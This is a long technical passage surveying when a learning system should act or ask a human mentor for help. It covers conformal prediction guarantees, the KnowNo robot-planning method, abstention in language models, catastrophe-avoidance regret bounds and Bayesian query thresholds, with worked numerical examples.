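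Suppose acting would be catastrophic in exactly one of 1,000 cases, nothing about that case gives it away, and the cases arrive in random order. The learner calibrates on the first 999 and then faces the last one. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the last case is the catastrophic one, and then all 999 calibration cases look safe. So if a learner acts after 999 safe cases, no formula can guarantee an error rate below 0.1% from exchangeability alone.

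At the minimum sample size, the threshold is the largest calibration score. A single odd answer from the mentor can then raise the threshold so far that the learner asks about nearly everything, though this is safer than asking too little.

### One calibration set, one patient

The 90% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases, but a designer usually collects one set and keeps using it. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that the coverage of a particular set follows a Beta distribution. Here it is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The designer's set has a 46% chance of giving coverage below 90% and a 6% chance of giving coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*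 (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

A stricter threshold reduces this risk. If the designer uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance of coverage below 90% falls from 46% to 2.5%, although more actions pass and the learner usually has to query more. When errors must be very rare, the designer needs more cases too. With the minimum number, there is still a chance of more than a third that the true rate of misses (cases in which the mentor's action fails to pass) is above the target. To be 95% sure that it isn't, the designer needs about three times as many:

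| Tolerated error rate | Cases for any usable threshold | Cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 | About 3 million |

A patient may reasonably want to know the chance of error for someone like them, but neither of these guarantees provides it. Suppose 5% of patients are allergic to the drug and the system gets all of them wrong. If the mentor's action passes for 95% of the other patients, overall coverage is still just above 90%.

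Without further assumptions, a method cannot in general guarantee coverage in each particular situation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) attributes this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. A situation described by continuous measurements has no chance of recurring exactly. Suppose a second world is identical except that, very rarely, this exact situation arises and the mentor chooses some particular action in it. To meet the guarantee in the second world, the method must let that action pass at least $1-e$ of the time in this situation. It must then do the same in the first world, because the calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both.

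This argument works for every action. With two actions and a tolerated error rate of 10%, each action must pass at least 90% of the time, so at most 20% of cases have exactly one passing action. The learner therefore has to query in at least 80% of cases, however easy they look. The unanimity rule had the same problem when the mentor could make an exception for any single input.

Designers can settle for coverage within groups by sorting cases into groups in advance and calculating a separate threshold for each. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that this gives the promised coverage in every group. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) applies the method to a text classifier that hands uncertain cases to people. With a single threshold and a 90% target, coverage was too low in the hard languages and higher than necessary in the well-resourced ones. Separate thresholds met the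 target in every language, but some languages needed far more human review than others.

Calibrating each group separately works for languages because the system can tell which language it is reading, but it won't protect patients whose allergy isn't in their records. Each group also needs enough calibration cases of its own. An error rate of 0.1% in each of 20 groups takes 999 cases per group, or 19,980 in total.

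### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person. In one of its examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and a robot that guesses might start a fire.

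Their system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, then adds a fifth option for anything not listed. It labels the options A to E, scores each by the model's probability for its letter, and keeps those that pass the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from those that passed, or stops the robot if the right one isn't there. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples and made the threshold strict enough to meet the target for 99% of calibration sets.

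Tasks with several steps are harder because the risks add up and each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration case and score it by the step at which the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. If the correct action passes the threshold at that step, it passes at every other step too, so the robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time without knowing what comes later.

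The calibration tasks cover situations in which all the robot's earlier actions were correct. The robot stays in such a situation as long as the correct action passes the threshold at each step, because it either takes that action itself or gets it from the person. It can go wrong only at a step where the correct action fails to pass, and that task already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

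They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a rule that adds options, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a set level. They tuned that level so that both methods produced the same share of correct plans in simulation.

| Experiment | Rule | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
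|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Cumulative probability | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Cumulative probability | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than the comparison rule, but it still asked often. In the sorting experiment it needed help at least once in 92% of trials to reach a target of only 75%, partly because many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Replacing the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E, left the share of correct plans in the kitchen experiment at 87% but raised the help rate from 67% to 86%, as the theory predicts for a worse model.

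In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out its plans. The guarantee covers only the plans, and it assumes that the robot can carry them out and that the person answers faithfully.

Irreversible errors require much stricter targets than these. Labeling the 400 examples for single-step tasks took about an hour and a half. At that pace, labeling a million would take 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

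### Later work on robots and language models

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams. If each of five robots has ten possible actions, the team has 100,000 joint actions to score. The planner instead has the robots choose in turn, each with its own prediction set, so the user can also see which robot needs help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by training the language model to account for the conformal step, so that fewer options pass the threshold.

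*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible movement sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and has a language model judge which outcomes fit the instruction. The model can also choose "none of the above". If several options pass, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to correct its movements and learns from the correction.

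When several actions are acceptable, KnowNo guarantees that the set contains at least one of them. Yuan and colleagues calibrate the set to contain all of them, so the robot asks about a preference the person hasn't stated instead of guessing it.

On a cup-moving task, people had to intervene for 6% of the time steps with the new method, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several trained policies disagreed. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, since a question counts as a single step however long the person takes to answer. The coverage results are also uncertain. With 80 calibration cases and a target of 85%, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points under the Beta distribution. The measured coverage is noisier still because there were only 40 test cases.

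Developers of language models use similar rules to decide when a model should decline to answer. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* describes a method by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues that measures how well a model's repeated answers agree and calibrates a threshold for abstaining to bound the hallucination rate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) instead uses the confidence a model states in words. The model answers a multiple-choice question if its adjusted confidence is above a calibrated threshold and otherwise defers to a person.

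Free-form answers are harder to calibrate because the same correct answer can take many forms. Some methods count an answer as correct if it meets a looser standard, but *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* warns that this may let through incomplete or misleading answers. The guarantee then applies to meeting that standard, which may be a poor proxy for correctness.

*READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, argues that a deferral rate can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. The paper therefore tests the human reviewers as part of the system. This seems right, given how quickly the testers of Anthropic's coding agent stopped noticing dangerous commands.

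### When acting changes the inputs

The sequence-level rule accounts for the effects of the robot's actions within a task, but not for changes between tasks. A robot that tidies a kitchen every day soon works in a kitchen it has arranged itself, and its users learn which instructions it understands. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible in such sequential settings.

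A small change in the inputs can break a guarantee of a very low error rate. Suppose 1% of new cases are of a kind that never appeared in calibration, and the learner gets all of them wrong. A guaranteed error rate of 10% then rises to at most 10.9%, which hardly matters, but one of 0.1% can rise to 1.1%, eleven times what the designer promised.

The designer can recalibrate, as Yuan and colleagues do after each round of training changes their robot's behavior. But if the designer calibrates only on cases the learner queried, the data leave out every case in which the learner was confident, including those it got wrong. The learner could also query at random, even when only one action passes, as Gangrade and colleagues have it do. This would give the designer a fair sample, but at a rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 answers takes about 100,000 cases.

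Adaptive methods don't need exchangeability at all. A simple one adjusts the threshold $q_t$ after every step $t$:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - e)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the mentor's action failed to pass and 0 if it passed, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Each miss raises the threshold so that more actions pass, and each step without a miss lowers it slightly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, every action passes once the threshold reaches 1, so it can never exceed $1+\eta$. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ steps, from a starting threshold of at least 0, gives

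$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \;=\; e + \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T} \;\le\; e + \frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. With $e = 1\%$, $\eta = 0.05$ and 10,000 steps, there are at most 121 misses.

The first of those misses could be a fatal overdose. The method would then raise the threshold by about 0.05, too late to help the patient. Without further misses, it would keep lowering the threshold until the mentor's action failed to pass again. The method targets a miss rate of 1%, and only a miss can show that the threshold is too low.

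This simple method also requires the mentor's answer after every step. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) handles partial feedback that an adversary may control. The excess over the target error rate shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln|H|/T}$, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules and $T$ is the number of steps. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 steps, the excess is 2.6 percentage points, ignoring constants. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 6.9 million steps, and the result would still be an average.

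For irreversible errors, the guarantee has to cover the whole run, as a KWIK guarantee does, or limit the total risk of catastrophe. In principle, KnowNo's multi-step rule could provide this if the designer treated the learner's entire deployment as one task. To guarantee that 99% of deployments would be free of errors, the designer would need calibration data from at least 99 complete deployments, with the mentor's answer at every step.

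## Avoiding irreversible errors without a prior

A learner can make many errors safely if each one is almost harmless. The unanimity rule and conformal prediction, however, count harmless and fatal errors alike. In their 2024 paper on asking for help, Plaut and colleagues instead bound the chance of catastrophe. Their method needs no prior, but it depends on measuring how similar two situations are.

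### Payoffs as chances of avoiding catastrophe

At each step $t$, the learner receives an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation. It then takes an action $y_t$, or queries the mentor and does what the mentor would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs:

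$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The learner never observes these payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. A driver who crosses an icy bridge safely doesn't learn whether the risk was 1% or 10%. All the learner's feedback therefore comes from the mentor's answers.

To measure regret, the published version of the paper compares the logarithms of the mentor's and the learner's chances of avoiding catastrophe, instead of subtracting one chance from the other:

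$$R = \log\frac{\text{mentor's chance}}{\text{learner's chance}}$$

If $R$ is 0.01, the learner's chance is about 99% of the mentor's. The two chances never differ by more than $R$.

To decide when to ask, the learner has to infer something about inputs it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

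$$\big|\,\mu_t(x, \text{mentor's action at } x) - \mu_t(x, \text{mentor's action at } x')\,\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

If the learner does at $x$ what the mentor would do at $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. For example, if the mentor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably almost as safe.

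A Bayesian learner generalizes from one case to another through its hypotheses. Seeing the mentor steer round a jug makes some hypotheses more probable, and those hypotheses also make predictions about vases. Local generalization needs only distances to past cases, but a designer can be wrong about whether it holds, just as they can be wrong about a prior.

The assumption allows the mentor to choose different actions for two very similar inputs, but only if both actions are almost equally safe there. This rules out sudden jumps in risk. Suppose two patients' records differ only in an allergy, and a drug that is safe for one would certainly kill the other. The payoff of giving the drug falls from 1 to 0, so the assumption holds only if the records are at least $1/L$ apart. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good encoding of the inputs would not place such cases close together. The learner needs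 correct distances between inputs, but it doesn't need to know the encoding or $L$.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Even with local generalization, a learner can't always stay safe while asking rarely. Plaut and colleagues prove this by constructing a world with two actions, where the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of each section, but its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as $L$ allows.

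Both actions are harmless at the edges of each section, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives the learner no information about the others.

Suppose $L = 1$ and the learner makes 10,000 queries in a million steps, in a world with 100,000 sections. Its queries reach at most 10,000 sections, so it has to guess in the other 90,000 and takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each of these errors carries an average risk of one in 400,000. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about

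$$e^{-450{,}000/400{,}000} \approx 32\%,$$

although the mentor's is 100%.

Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of steps, which is 100,000 here. If there were one section for every step, a wrong action would do so little harm that regret would stay at about 1/8 however long the learner ran. If there were fewer sections than queries, the learner could ask about every section.

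If the number of queries grows as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 2% over a billion steps and four in a million over a trillion. For any learner whose query rate falls to zero, the worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe also tends to 0, even with a perfect mentor, so the gap between the learner's chance and the mentor's tends to 1.

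A prior wouldn't solve this problem. The proof averages over the coin tosses, so it also applies to a Bayesian learner that knows exactly how the world was generated. The learner fails because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. With $f$ sections, the class of possible policies has a VC dimension of $f$, which grows without limit as the run gets longer.

### Few errors, each of them cheap

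Plaut and colleagues' positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension $d$. It also limits the adversary, who may choose a distribution for each input but can't make any set of inputs more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 0.01$, for example, the adversary can make a region up to 100 times as likely, but can't pick an exact input.

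The adversary can choose exact inputs if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the lowest mistake bound any learner can achieve for the class.

Before the run starts, the designer replaces the class with a cover, a finite but often enormous list of policies that includes a close match for every policy in the class. Every policy on the list starts with the same weight. At each step, the learner does the following:

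1. With probability $p$, query the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that predicted a different action.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy from the list at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and see which action it proposes.
3. Look for a recorded input within distance $r$ on which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is one, take the action.
4. If there is none, query the mentor and record the input with the answer.

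The weighting method, Hedge, is standard in online learning, and its weights resemble posterior probabilities. In one version from the 2025 paper, a wrong prediction divides a policy's weight by $e \approx 2.7$, relative to policies that were right. A Bayesian update would do the same if each policy gave the mentor's answer $e$ times less probability when it predicted a different action than when it predicted that answer. But the guarantee holds whichever policy in the class is the mentor's, so the weights don't have to be anyone's real probabilities.

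Hedge limits the number of errors. With $N$ policies on the list, the expected number of wrong proposals is at most

$$\frac{\log N}{p^2},$$

plus a small number that arise because the list may not contain the mentor's exact policy. With $p = 10\%$, this is 100 times $\log N$.

The distance check limits how much safety each error can lose. Whenever the learner acts on a proposal, the mentor has taken the same action on some input within distance $r$ of the current one, so by local generalization the action is at most $Lr$ less safe than the mentor's.

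Suppose $L = 1$, $r = 0.0001$ and $p = 10\%$, and ignore the factor $\log N$. Over a million steps, the learner makes about 100 errors, each adding at most a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most about 1%. The method needs both Hedge and the distance check. Any of the 100 errors could be fatal if the learner used Hedge alone. With only the distance check, it could make a small error on every step, and a million risks of 0.01% would make catastrophe almost certain.

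The distance check also adds queries. Plaut and colleagues point out that a wrong proposal can trigger a query right beside a recorded input on which the mentor took the other action. Recorded inputs can therefore be less than $r$ apart, so spacing alone does not limit how many there are. In their proof, they count the queries that follow wrong proposals separately, using Hedge's bound on the number of such proposals.

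### How much safety the mentor's time buys

A smaller $r$ makes errors cheaper but triggers more queries, and a larger $p$ reduces the number of errors but also requires more queries. Plaut and colleagues set both according to the planned number of steps. Up to constants and logarithms, this gives

$$\text{regret} \sim T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{queries} \sim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

For a million steps, the formulas give:

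| Input dimension $n$ | Distance $r$ | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

The figures in the regret column are too low because they omit $L$, $d$, $\sigma$ and a logarithm that is about 14 for a million steps. Restoring only the logarithm raises the regret to about 0.14 in one dimension and 7 in ten dimensions. A regret of 7 guarantees the learner only about a thousandth of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe. The query figures are more reliable because they equal the expected number of random queries, $pT$. The distance check adds further queries.

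Even with a single input number, the mentor has to make a tenth of the decisions, and answering those 100,000 queries at 100 a day would take nearly three years. With ten numbers, which is few for a patient record and far fewer than the thousands in a camera image, the mentor makes at least 72% of the decisions and the guarantee is still too weak to be useful.

Dimension matters so much because the learner needs a recorded case near almost every input it might meet. Cells of width 0.1 divide a line of length 1 into 10 parts, but they divide a ten-dimensional unit cube into 10 billion.

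A longer run eventually helps, but in ten dimensions it takes $10^{42}$ steps to reduce the regret figure from 0.52 to 0.01. The mentor would still have to answer on a tenth of those steps, because in these formulas the query rate is the square root of the regret figure, whatever the dimension.

Total regret falls as the run gets longer, even though each extra step adds an opportunity for catastrophe, because the designer sets $r$ and $p$ for the whole run in advance. In one dimension, a learner built for 1,000 steps uses a distance of 0.01, while one built for a million uses 0.0001 and is therefore more careful from the start.

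The main theorem doesn't cover thresholds with fully adversarial inputs, because thresholds on a continuous line have infinite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues give a simpler method for such cases in one dimension. The learner divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval it encounters, and repeats that answer there. After a set number of inputs, it splits an interval in half and makes sure it has an answer in each half.

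Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, $L = 1$, and the learner starts with 20,000 intervals and splits each one after 50 inputs. With a threshold policy, errors can occur only in the interval where the mentor's answer changes. This interval keeps halving, and so does the cost of an error in it. The total added risk over a million steps is at most

$$50 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots\right) = 0.005.$$

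The same proof limits the number of queries to about 60,000. These figures have no hidden constants and hold for any sequence of inputs.

Yu and Blanchard's negative result on adversarial input sequences doesn't contradict this. They count every error equally, but here the learner can tolerate errors because they happen where the two actions are almost equally safe.

### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

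A robot that stands still avoids most catastrophes but doesn't do its task. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to an agent that also has to earn reward. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, where its current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Some actions lead to states from which the agent can never return, and nobody resets it.

Here, regret is the total reward the mentor would earn on a separate run from the same start, minus the total the agent earns. Some earlier definitions measure only how well an agent does in the states it reaches. By those definitions, an agent in Hell in the Heaven or Hell problem is optimal, because its actions there make no difference. Under the new definition, if the mentor would have gone to Heaven, the agent's regret grows with every remaining step.

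The agent in this paper starts with no recorded inputs, so the distance check makes it query the mentor at the first step, and it follows the mentor to Heaven.

The proof shows that a learner that is good enough at avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor, without any change to the algorithm. It splits the lost reward into two parts. One part comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the other from reaching worse states. If $\rho$ is the learner's total regret in the catastrophe problem, measured by adding up the lost payoffs, then the actions cost at most $\rho$. Reaching worse states can cost up to $\rho$ on each of the $T$ steps, because one bad move can affect everything that follows. The total is at most

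$$(T+1)\,\rho.$$

If $\rho$ tends to zero, so does the lost reward per step. In the proof, Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that capture the chance of moving to certain states. They can do this because the learner never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and the catastrophe bound holds for every permitted choice of payoffs at once.

Both the lost reward and the number of queries grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million steps, each is about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the one-dimensional figure is an average loss of about 3% per step. That could mean a small loss on every step, or a 3% chance of falling into Hell at the start and no loss otherwise.

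The 2025 paper also improves the analysis of random queries. The number of errors now grows as $1/p$ instead of $1/p^2$, so in one dimension the learner could keep a regret of about 0.01 with 10,000 random queries instead of 100,000. The designer can also replace Hedge with any learner that has a good enough error bound when it sees every answer. The new bound still depends on covering the input space, so the method remains impractical in ten dimensions.

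Plaut and colleagues compare their agent with a Bayesian one by Kosoy (2019), which can eventually outperform a mentor that is safe but not optimal. Kosoy's guarantee requires finite numbers of states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee allows infinitely many of both, but it ensures only that the agent's reward comes close to the mentor's.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that has no mentor and must learn when to abstain. The learner has two actions and unbounded rewards, so a single action can do irreparable damage.

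### When the distances are wrong

The distance check offers some protection if the mentor's policy isn't in the class. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 1% of a million steps. Hedge's bound then allows about 10,000 more errors. With $L = 1$ and $r = 0.0001$, each error still lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01%, but they add up to a regret of about 1. The learner is guaranteed only about 37% of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe.

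Nothing comparable protects the learner if its distances are wrong. Plaut and colleagues assume the learner can measure distance perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They call building such a detector a major open problem.

In experiments with the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reported that letting the agent ask for help mostly worked, but that the methods had substantial weaknesses.

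Plaut describes a later version in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut's explanation is that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. If the learner measured distance by comparing pixels, a screen with the coin in a new place would be very close to thousands of training screens, even though the right action might differ.

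The two best methods were simple: one asked for help when the agent gave no action a high probability, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut thinks the second worked because an agent that has played for a long time has probably missed the coin, and missing it does no harm in CoinRun. If the agent were pursuing a harmful goal, help would often come too late.

A poor distance measure can cause too many queries or too few. If a kitchen robot's measure is sensitive to lighting, the robot may ask about the same worktop every morning and evening, which is annoying but easy to notice. A measure that overlooks something important is more dangerous, because the learner treats new situations as familiar and acts without asking.

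Random queries can reveal this problem, as they can with the unanimity rule. The designer can check how often the mentor disagrees with the proposed action on inputs that pass the distance check. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the distances are wrong, because local generalization allows it where the mentor's action and the proposed one are almost equally safe. So the designer also has to ask the mentor how much harm the proposed action would have done, which the learner can't find out by itself.

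Suppose the distance measure ignores allergies and the learner queries at random on 10% of steps. If it proposes the drug for every allergic patient, an average of nine will receive it before a random query reveals the error. The algorithm then only lowers the weights of the policies that proposed the drug. If every policy on the list ignores allergies, the learner will keep giving the drug to allergic patients until a person intervenes.

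## Setting the query threshold from a posterior

The methods above limit errors without estimating how likely each one is. A Bayesian learner can use its posterior to estimate the harm it would do by acting, and query its mentor whenever that harm outweighs the burden of asking.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a hospital's system must give a patient a drug, withhold it, or ask the doctor. The loss is 1,000 for giving the drug to someone it would harm, 10 for withholding it from someone who needs it, and 1 for asking. If $p$ is the posterior probability of harm, the expected loss is $1000p$ for giving the drug, $10(1-p)$ for withholding it, and 1 for asking. To minimize expected loss, the system should give the drug if $p$ is below 0.1%, withhold it if $p$ is above 90%, and ask in between.

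In general, let $\ell(h,a)$ be the loss from action $a$ if hypothesis $h$ is true, and let $c$ be the cost of a query. The learner queries when even the best action has an expected loss above $c$:

$$\min_a \sum_h p(h \mid D)\,\ell(h,a) > c$$

Chow described this kind of rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for a system that knows the true probabilities. The version above, from Franc and Paplham's *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025), uses a posterior learned from limited data. If every error has a loss of 1, the learner asks when its most probable answer has a probability below $1-c$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the loss for asking vary with the input, so it could be higher at 3 a.m. than at noon.

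Chow's rule minimizes the learner's average loss over worlds drawn from the prior. This average is a weighted sum over every combination of situation and data the learner might meet, with weights that come from the prior. The rule minimizes the sum by choosing the option with the lowest expected loss for each combination. It can still do badly in a particular world, and if the posterior probabilities are wrong, other thresholds may do better.

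Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, Chow's rule also limits how often the learner is wrong when it acts without asking. If an error has a loss of 1 and a query has a loss of 0.05, the learner acts only when its chance of being wrong is at most 5%. On average over the prior, at most 5% of these actions are wrong.

However, the rule considers each decision in isolation. Suppose an error carries a loss of 100, a question carries a loss of 1, and there is a 0.5% chance that the system has misunderstood the doctor's policy on a common condition. The expected loss from not asking about one patient is 0.5, less than the loss from asking, so the system doesn't ask. But if it treats 1,000 such patients and never learns the outcomes, the total expected loss is 500, which a single question could have prevented. A learner that expects similar cases should therefore include an answer's value for those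 cases when deciding whether to ask.

### Thresholds without a price on harm

Chow's rule requires the designer to say how many questions are as bad as one death, a weighting that Plaut and colleagues avoid. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider two goals that don't need this weighting. The designer can fix the share of cases the mentor will handle and minimize the error rate among the rest, or fix that error rate and minimize the number of queries. They prove that the best rule for either goal still queries when the expected loss is above a threshold. The goal affects only the threshold, but calculating the threshold requires the distribution of cases.

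Suppose a system's cases fall into three groups:

| Share of cases | Chance of error if the system acts |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% |

If the doctor can answer 5% of cases, the system should ask about the riskiest group, which leaves an error rate of 0.4% among the others. If the target is instead an error rate of 0.2%, the system can act on all the easy cases and about 30% of the middle group, chosen at random, and ask about the remaining 16% of cases.

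The second result is troubling when errors are irreversible. The system treats some patients in the middle group without asking, even though their risk is 2%, ten times the target, because the easy cases bring down the average. A fixed limit on each patient's risk avoids this but requires more queries.

### When the mentor seems to choose at random

Expected loss combines uncertainty about the mentor's policy with uncertainty from randomness in the policy itself. More data reduces only the first kind, so the mentor's choice can remain unpredictable even when the policy is known.

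Franc and Paplham separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from noise that it can't by comparing the learner with a predictor that knows the true hypothesis. They subtract that predictor's expected loss from the learner's, and the learner abstains when the difference exceeds a set threshold. In their example, the learner predicts a number from an input $x$, and the noise in that number has a variance of 2.66 at $x = 0$, the most common input. A learner that abstains whenever its total uncertainty exceeds 2 will never predict there, however much data it has. The new rule eventually lets it predict, because the remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from noise.

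Whether a learner with a mentor should use this rule depends on why the mentor seems random. If a doctor is indifferent between two equally good drugs, further questions waste time. But the doctor's choices may look random only because the doctor can see that a patient is pale and the learner can't. The learner can then use that information only by asking, and this rule would stop it from asking.

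### Averaging or taking the worst case

Suppose a learner has three hypotheses about an action. The action is safe under two of them, each with a posterior probability of 0.49, and fatal under the third, which has a probability of 0.02. The average probability of death is 2%, so a learner with a 5% credibility threshold acts, while a learner that considers the worst case over all three hypotheses asks its mentor.

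The 5% threshold is questionable here because, under Chow's rule, it implies that a death is only 20 times as bad as a question. If a death is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.0001% and the averaging learner queries too.

The two rules also differ in how much they depend on exact probabilities. If the 0.02 was a guess and the right figure is 0.10, the averaging learner with a 5% threshold should have asked. The worst-case learner asks in both cases, because its decision depends only on whether the third hypothesis is plausible enough to consider. But a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, if it is considered, can block an action as effectively as one with a probability of one half.

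*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defends planning for the worst case when an agent shouldn't average over its uncertainty. It argues that the posterior average may be the wrong objective if the model class is misspecified or the environment responds to the agent's policy. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of admissible ways to evaluate its policies and chooses the policy whose lowest value over that set is highest.

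### Two ways to define a plausible set

A worst-case rule needs some way to leave out far-fetched hypotheses, or it would almost always query. The hypotheses it keeps form its plausible set. Cohen and Hutter rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and take them from the top until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use a different test. If $w_n$ is the posterior probability of the hypothesis ranked $n$-th, they keep it when

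$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m.$$

The hypothesis must have at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of all the hypotheses ranked at or above it, including itself. In the example with the fatal action, the choice of $\beta$ or $\alpha$ determines whether the worst-case rule queries at all:

| Setting | Is the third hypothesis in the set? | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.95$ | No, the first two already cover 98% | Acts |
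| $\beta = 0.99$ | Yes | Queries |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | No, 0.02 is below 0.05 | Acts |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | Yes | Queries |

The definitions differ more when there are many hypotheses. With a million equally probable hypotheses, $\beta = 0.95$ keeps 950,001 of them, but $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps only 100 and leaves out 99.99% of the posterior. The set defined by $\alpha$ never contains more than $1/\alpha$ hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior probability of the mentor's true policy, which the designer has to estimate.

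### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over a set of plausible world-models. Suppose it can give a drug or wait, and its set contains three models, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Giving the drug is worth 0.9 under the first two and 0 under the third, and waiting is worth 0.4 under all three. The drug's average value is 0.88, but its worst-case value is 0, so the agent waits.

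To decide whether to query, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world, and queries if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, for example one between 0 and 2. If the agent is sure that the mentor would give the drug, there is a 98% chance that it samples a world where the mentor earns 0.9, which is 0.5 more than waiting is worth. The random amount is below 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent queries about 25% of the time.

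The agent waits because the drug is dangerous, but it asks only because the mentor might do better than waiting. The only exception is when every policy has a worst-case value of 0, in which case the agent always queries. That would happen here if the agent couldn't wait.

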